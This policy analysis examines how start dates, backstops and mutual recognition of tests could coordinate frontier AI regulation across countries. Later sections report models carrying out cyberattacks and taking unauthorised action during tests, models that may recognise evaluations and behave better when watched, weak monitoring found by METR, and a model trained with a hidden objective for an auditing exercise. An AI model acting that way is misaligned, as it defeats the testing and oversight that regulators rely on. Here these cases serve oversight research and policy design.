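A trigger replaces the start date with a condition, usually that enough other countries have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, adopted in December 1997, needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of the industrialised group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced about 36%, pulled out in 2001. Without Russia's 17%, the remaining countries could reach only about 47%, so the treaty could not start unless Russia joined. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

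The condition protected early ratifiers from acting alone, but it gave Russia a veto and a reason to wait. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not taken effect because all 44 countries on a list must ratify it first. A trigger can also work quickly. The Paris climate agreement had a similar 55% condition and took effect within eleven months, after the United States and China joined at the same time. However, Paris let each country choose its own target, so joining was less of a burden.

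A trigger for frontier AI rules would probably depend on the United States too, since most of the leading developers are American. If the condition required a large share of the world's leading developers or AI computing power, the United States could stop the rules from taking effect anywhere.

### Look-back clauses

A look-back clause also covers products released before a rule takes effect, so a firm that rushes a release only delays having to comply. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, including drugs that had reached the American market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The FDA took more than two decades to review over 3,400 products and found about 1,050 of them ineffective.

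The EU's AI Act also covers older general-purpose models, but gives their developers until August 2027 to comply. That works for a model that runs on its developer's computers, since the developer can change or withdraw it. If the weights are public, the developer can still write the missing documents but can't add safeguards to copies that other people hold.

### Standstills

Merger law has used standstills for decades. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, which officials can extend by asking for more information. If the government has not acted by the end of the wait, the companies may go ahead.

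One country's standstill can delay a deal everywhere. When Britain blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in April 2023, Microsoft waited until October to complete it, although the EU had approved the deal in May. A standstill on publishing a model's weights would also delay their release everywhere, because a developer can't publish them in only some countries. But a developer that runs the model itself can keep it out of the country with the standstill and release it elsewhere.

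The weakness of a standstill is that the review may run late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore work only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to meet its deadlines. Removing the deadline would solve this, but would let an understaffed agency hold back a useful model indefinitely.

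### The minimum tax and its backstop

A backstop lets countries that have adopted a rule act against firms from a country that has not. The best-known example is part of the global minimum tax, which requires multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million to pay an effective rate of at least 15%, according to Regfollower, a tax news site. Governments agreed on the plan in October 2021, and many began applying it in 2024, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

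Countries collect any missing tax in a fixed order:

1. The country where the group earns the profit may collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country collects it under the income inclusion rule.
3. If the home country has not adopted the rules, other countries where the group operates collect it under the undertaxed profits rule, which is the backstop.

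Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes the profit at 5%. Leaving aside a deduction for staff and buildings, the missing tax is

(15% − 5%) × €100 million = €10 million

If neither that country nor the parent's home country collects it, two other countries may. They split it according to their shares of the group's employees and physical assets, weighted equally. A country with 60% of the employees and 80% of the assets gets 70%, or €7 million, and the other gets €3 million.

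The group pays the same €10 million whichever country collects it, so it gains nothing from having a parent in a country that adopts the rules late. That country gives up revenue it could have collected, which is a reason to adopt the rules. A common start date or a trigger does not create this incentive.

### The 2026 arrangement for American companies

The United States supported the minimum tax at first, but in January 2025 withdrew and threatened retaliatory taxes, according to the accounting network PKF. In June the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups. Objections, including from some EU members, lasted into December, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Temporary protection for American companies expired at the end of the year, and on 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and territories in the negotiations accepted the exemption.

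Groups with an American parent can opt out of both the income inclusion rule and the backstop for financial years that start in 2026 or later. The official reason, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes abroad, according to the accounting firm RSM. Other countries can qualify for the same treatment, but as of January 2026 only the United States had.

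If the group in the example has an American parent, the two other countries now collect nothing. The country where the group earned the profit can still take the €10 million. If that country doesn't, the group owes only what American law requires, which may be less because the American minimum tax on foreign profits averages a company's taxes across countries.

The arrangement is an equivalence decision made after a threat. It left much of the tax in place, since other groups are still subject to all three rules and every country can still tax profits earned on its own territory. But the backstop failed against the late country with the most power to retaliate, which also has the most frontier AI developers.

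Under a backstop for AI, a country that adopts rules early might make access to its market depend on how a developer handles its models everywhere. If the developer published an untested model from a country without a testing rule, the early country could fine it or bar its other products. The backstop would have no effect on a developer that sells nothing in the early country, and it might bring tariffs, which American officials have already used as leverage against the EU's digital rules.

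### Counting the releases that escape

Suppose countries A, B and C adopt the same rule for new models, and it starts in month 0 in A, month 10 in B and month 24 in C. A developer releases a model in all three countries every four months, beginning in month 0. A's rule covers every release. The releases in months 0, 4 and 8 come before B's rule starts, and the six from month 0 to month 20 come before C's. The table counts a model once for each country where it was released before the rule started.

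| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dates | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Common date in month 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Common date in month 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Latest date of month 10, with earlier starts allowed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Trigger, with no start until two countries have adopted | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Look-back clauses in B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backstop run by A from month 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

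A common date in month 10 doesn't reduce the total, because C's residents gain protection from three models and A's residents lose it. The developer's location matters more if it publishes its weights. With the common date, a developer in C would publish three models before its home rule began, instead of six, while one in A would publish three instead of none.

Month 10 is also optimistic. If C can't be ready by then and the others insist on a single date, they will probably settle on month 24, which doubles the total. Common dates tend to slip towards the slowest country's date, and the Basel dates slipped even without a formal renegotiation among all the members. The trigger also does worse than separate dates unless it persuades C to adopt much sooner.

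The look-back clauses score zero because the rule eventually covers every model. But the model released in month 0 is available in C for 24 months before any duty applies to it. The waits for all early models total 18 months in B and 84 in C.

The figure of zero for the backstop assumes that the developer wants to sell in A. If the developer stays out of A, three models escape B's rule and six escape C's. A second backstop, run by B from month 10, would cut the number that escape C's rule to three.

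### Amodei's plan

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for a law on companies at or near the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, describes in detail:

- Developers assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
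- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do.
- Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Regulators hold back models that pass set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

The wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, would pause internal use, so it would cover models that laws triggered by release miss. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January.

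In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly short. He supposes that there might be six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

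A wait that binds only American companies would create a timing gap of its own. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait delayed the Americans by a full 90 days, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. Amodei therefore wants an agreement with China and continued controls on chip exports. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that these two aims conflict, because if the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, China has little reason to limit AI research, its best chance of catching up. The article proposes equal access to chips in return for a mutual limit on AI research. That might persuade China to agree, but it would also give up the American lead, which LawAI acknowledges would meet strong resistance.

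Amodei's outline contains no start date, but it would do more than the other proposals to align dates within the United States. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. The federal duties would then apply in every state by the same date, while California could keep its earlier dates, as in the fourth row of the table. President Trump's order against state AI laws aims at a single national standard instead, and any federal bill would normally need his signature. Amodei also intends his principles for laws in other countries, but each government would choose its own start date.

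### The open letter

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which endorses the request, stresses that it concerns future coordination and doesn't call for a slowdown now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), governments need to be involved because slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

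The letter would not align any start dates, but the tools its signatories want might provide a way to check that others are complying, which a trigger or a joint wait would need. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better. A government that had already monitored its own developers would at least know what it was asking other governments to do.

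### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
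- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are principles, with no start dates or penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute has also promised to publish international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may be more useful for timing. The EU postponed its high-risk duties because technical standards were late, so shared standards could remove one cause of delay.

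Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government is also waiting for common safeguards before it introduces its own AI law. If other governments take the same approach, the compact could delay national rules.

The G20 is also a difficult place to start. In September 2026 all its members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework that favours existing regulators over new ones. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that they still disagreed widely about oversight and safety. The British think tank Chatham House says in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs both the United States and China. Britain could begin with a smaller group, which Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, calls a "coalition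 of the willing". A small group can agree on dates more easily, but would need a backstop to affect developers outside it.

The EU is making its own attempt at coordination through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that the EU hopes the Democrats' gains in the November congressional elections will make US agreement more likely.

### Who gains from the rules?

Some critics call Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to its own advantage. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the conservative American site The Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from the rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

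The suspicion is reasonable where the plan imposes fixed costs, because a large company can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. Start-ups far from the frontier would be exempt, but a growing company would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor.

The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. It therefore slows the leader and gives followers time to catch up.

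A company could also benefit from the choice of start date if a law exempts models released before that date. Anthropic and its competitors will all have opinions about the date, and a look-back clause would give them less reason to lobby for a convenient one.

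## Mutual recognition of frontier AI tests and safety reports

A government that isn't ready to test frontier models could bring its rules into force sooner by accepting another government's test results, though it would also be accepting any mistakes in them. Testing such a model takes specialist staff, a lot of computing power and the developer's cooperation, and few governments have all of these.

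### Five things an authority could accept

The table runs from the least trust to the most.

| What the authority accepts | What it still does itself | What makes this safe |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Runs the tests and judges the results | Instructions so detailed that two laboratories get the same answer |
| Test results | Judges whether the results are good enough | Proof that the tested model, with its tools and safeguards, is the one on sale |
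| Accredited evaluators | Reads their findings and decides | A body that checks evaluators' skill and independence and can strike them off |
| A developer's safety report | Decides whether to act | The power to see the evidence behind the report |
| Another authority's final decision | Nothing, unless it suspends the arrangement | Similar laws, a similar tolerance of risk and prompt warning if the decision changes |

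In every row but the last, the authority keeps its own decision, as drug regulators do under reliance.

Test results are harder to share than test methods because a model's score depends partly on how hard the tester works at elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A model may fail a hacking task when it gets one attempt, then complete it with better tools and twenty attempts. If British testers get a model to carry out a cyberattack, Japanese testers can repeat the demonstration. If the British testers fail, the model may be harmless, or they may have stopped too soon. Authorities therefore have good reason to accept each other's findings that a model is dangerous more quickly than findings that it is safe.

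Accreditation would let an authority trust a laboratory without checking every result. Ordinary testing laboratories already benefit from international arrangements in which national accreditation bodies inspect one another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on AI governance, counts signing such an arrangement as one sign that a country can cooperate across borders. But a body with experience vetting food laboratories may not know how to vet people who test AI agents.

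Private AI evaluators work under individually negotiated contracts that often limit what they may disclose, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Another government could use those audits only if it knew who chose the auditors and what the auditors could see.

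### The network of testing institutes

Nine national governments and the EU have the beginnings of a shared testing system. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint testing exercises.

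| Date | What the members tested | Who led | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model's general knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Singapore, UK, US | Small differences in method affected the results |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Japan, Singapore, UK | Safeguards worked somewhat less well outside English |
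| July 2025 | AI agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity tasks | Singapore, UK | Testing agents needs its own methods |

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also lists Japan as a leader of the July 2025 exercise.

The first exercise shows why even friendly, well-equipped institutes find it difficult to recognise each other's test results. The second suggests that the results of a test in English may not apply to users in Nairobi.

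Adan and colleagues also looked at what each member did in the exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models. Kenya's institute annotated data in an earlier exercise and wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third, but no document shows it running a model. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues classify it as running tests that others had designed.

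Published documents may leave out some of what the members did. Still, an institute that has never run the tests will struggle to tell whether another institute ran them properly. If Kenya recognised British results today, it would be relying on Britain's reputation.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, according to the participant list from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American testing centre hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the centre, called the consensus reached there "preliminary" and promised to keep advocating for American interests.

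UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members agreed on in San Diego, including that evaluators should state their aim before they start and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, or on how much evaluators should disclose. In 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable, elicitation and record-keeping (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). This work belongs in the first row of the table because it harmonises methods without obliging any member to accept another's results.

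Britain and the United States have cooperated a little more closely. They signed an agreement on testing in April 2024, and later that year their institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes ran complementary tests before each release, but neither had the power to stop a release. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied similarly lacks the power to act on its findings.

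### What the EU and American rules accept

Other countries could recognise the safety documents that providers of the most advanced models write under the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. A signatory writes a framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and which levels of risk it will not accept, and sends the AI Office a report on each model. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one the signatory has already assessed or the signatory searches and can't find a suitable evaluator. The Code describes what qualifies evaluators but doesn't create a body to accredit them.

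The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The leading Chinese developers were also missing, so an authority that relied on signatories' safety reports would need another source of information about many downloadable models.

California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal rule on reporting critical safety incidents if the rule is at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and breaking that rule counts as breaking SB 53. This equivalence clause doesn't cover foreign rules, so an incident report to the EU's AI Office would not satisfy SB 53's reporting requirement.

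SB 53 also allows a developer to include its release report in a longer document, such as the technical description companies often publish with a new model, so one text can serve several regulators. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, but neither state has to accept the other's judgement of a developer's safety framework.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in *International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (2023). Governments would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI and check whether each country enforces them. It would certify the country as a whole, not its companies or models.

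Participating countries would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods that contain AI or were made using it, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The certifying organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so each new member would make it more costly for others to stay out.

Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether a foreign government supervises its airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico regained the top rating in September 2023. The restriction had applied to all Mexican airlines because of a failing at their regulator, which gave them a reason to press the government to fix it.

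For AI, such a system would work as a backstop, because a country that adopted its rules late would lose trade while it waited. Inspectors would also need less secret information, since they would examine the regulator instead of testing every model. But a certificate for the country doesn't prove that any particular model is safe, and an import ban can't easily stop a file that people download. The ban on goods has also become less practical since 2023, because companies in almost every industry now use AI to write software and run offices, and a customs officer would have trouble finding a product made without it.

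No government has set up the organisation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites the idea, but the testing network certifies nobody, and the United States uses chip export controls for its own security aims. The two leading AI powers are not close to a joint scheme either. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the American president refused to cooperate soon after a summit with Xi Jinping.

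### What METR found behind Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 covers models the company had not released. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

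Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

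They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

If a foreign authority had accepted the report in August, it would have recorded a low risk, and METR's reviewers would have agreed. But if the risk is low only because the models can't do enough damage, that conclusion may no longer hold as soon as a stronger model arrives. An authority that had recognised the conclusion without checking the reasons would not know to reassess the risk.

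METR had much more access when it examined another part of the report, on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic set its warning threshold at double the pace of progress before AI began to help, and reported that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An authority that relied on the public report would have seen only Anthropic's conclusion.

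Having more access did not mean METR could tell others more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers explain that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. That reason is understandable, but a foreign regulator must still either trust METR's judgement or ask Anthropic for the same access.

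### One model, three authorities

A concurrent review would give each authority that access at the same time. The sketch below borrows from Project Orbis and the Access Consortium, the joint drug reviews described earlier. The reviewers are the EU's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American testing centre, and the 60-day review period is an assumption.

1. On day 0 the developer gives all three the same file and access to the same version of the model. The file contains the safety framework, the developer's own test results and a description of the safeguards. A short annex covers each country's legal requirements.
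2. By day 5 the authorities choose a leader for each risk. The Americans might take cyberattacks, the British loss of control and the AI Office biological weapons. All three also run one small identical test to reveal differences between their laboratories.
3. By day 30 they finish testing and send the developer a single list of questions. It has ten days to answer.
4. By day 50 each leader has shared its report and the other two have checked it.
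5. On day 60 each authority announces its own decision, with reasons. It may extend the clock once, by 30 days, if it explains why.

The rules about the file and the questions matter to companies. Skerritt and colleagues report that Access members ask for different amounts of manufacturing data, and that some companies respond by leaving a country out or avoiding the scheme. Companies also asked for a single set of questions instead of a growing series. AI companies would probably welcome a joint process too, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they would prefer some harmonisation between the institutes.

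Under current law, only the AI Office could enforce its decision, so the review would have to be voluntary or wait for new laws. Because a full review would be too slow for every minor update, the authorities could reserve it for models significantly more capable than their predecessors and check smaller changes in a few days.

### How the review could fail

Dividing the work in step 2 saves effort, but fewer people look for each danger. Suppose a competent authority overlooks a serious danger one time in ten, and an authority checking its report notices half of those mistakes. If errors are independent, the arrangements compare as follows.

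| Arrangement for three risk areas | Full assessments | Chance that everyone misses the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Every authority tests every area | 9 | 0.1% |
| One authority leads on each area and two check its report | 3 | 2.5% |
| One authority leads on each area and the others accept its verdict | 3 | 10% |
| The developer chooses the assessor, and the weakest misses 30% | 3 | 30% |

The first figure is too optimistic, because the authorities would use many of the same methods and the same source of information. But the table shows that step 4, which adds only two checks of each report, cuts the chance of a miss from 10% to 2.5%.

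The last row describes shopping for an assessor, which Ahern fears could happen with the EU's national AI sandboxes. It has happened with medical devices, whose makers can choose which European body certifies them. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant similar in design to one already withdrawn over safety concerns, and found a certifier willing to approve it. In the AI review, the authorities would choose the leaders, so the developer could not pick the most lenient one.

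National security would complicate mutual recognition in ways that better procedures can't fully fix. An institute that tests AI models for biological weapons risks may not want to share its test questions, because they could help someone build a weapon. The Canadian institute therefore recommends openness about aims and methods but "selective disclosure" of dangerous details. Other authorities would then have to check a report without seeing everything behind it.

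A government can also cut off its partners' access to a model. If a joint review of Fable 5 had been under way when the American order came in June 2026, British and European testers would have lost access on the same day as everyone else.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, so three authorities could all record the same misleading result. Testing can also be dangerous, as when AI agents took unauthorised action during British tests. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) says researchers still need ways to decide which findings about a laboratory's safety controls another team can reuse. Until then, three authorities testing the same agent would each need to check their own containment.

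### Peer assessment, expiry and suspension

Before authorities rely on one another's tests, they should check how well each institute detects dangerous abilities. They could secretly train a dangerous ability into each of several models and see which institutes find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise using a model trained to have a hidden objective. Three of four teams found the objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

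Suppose a good institute finds 90% of planted dangers and a poor one finds half. If the test uses five models and the pass mark is four, the good institute passes 92% of the time and the poor one 19%. With ten models and a pass mark of eight, those figures are 93% and 5%. The longer test therefore fails more poor institutes without failing more good ones. Failing must also have consequences, or members will ignore the result, as the EU did with its poor grade from the Basel Committee. An institute that failed could still take part in reviews but not lead one.

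Recognition should also expire, as Britain's adequacy decisions do. The expiry date should depend on the company as well as the model, because developers use new models internally before they release them. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than a single review when a model goes on sale. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so six months would be a natural limit. Recognition should end earlier if the company starts using a significantly stronger model internally, since METR's reassurance about Anthropic depended on what the models couldn't yet do.

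Finally, each authority needs the right to suspend recognition at once, such as after a serious incident or a partner failing its exam. It should give its reasons within days, so that it can't easily use safety as cover for a trade dispute. Because suspension can't recall published weights, a developer that plans to publish them should wait until all three authorities have decided.
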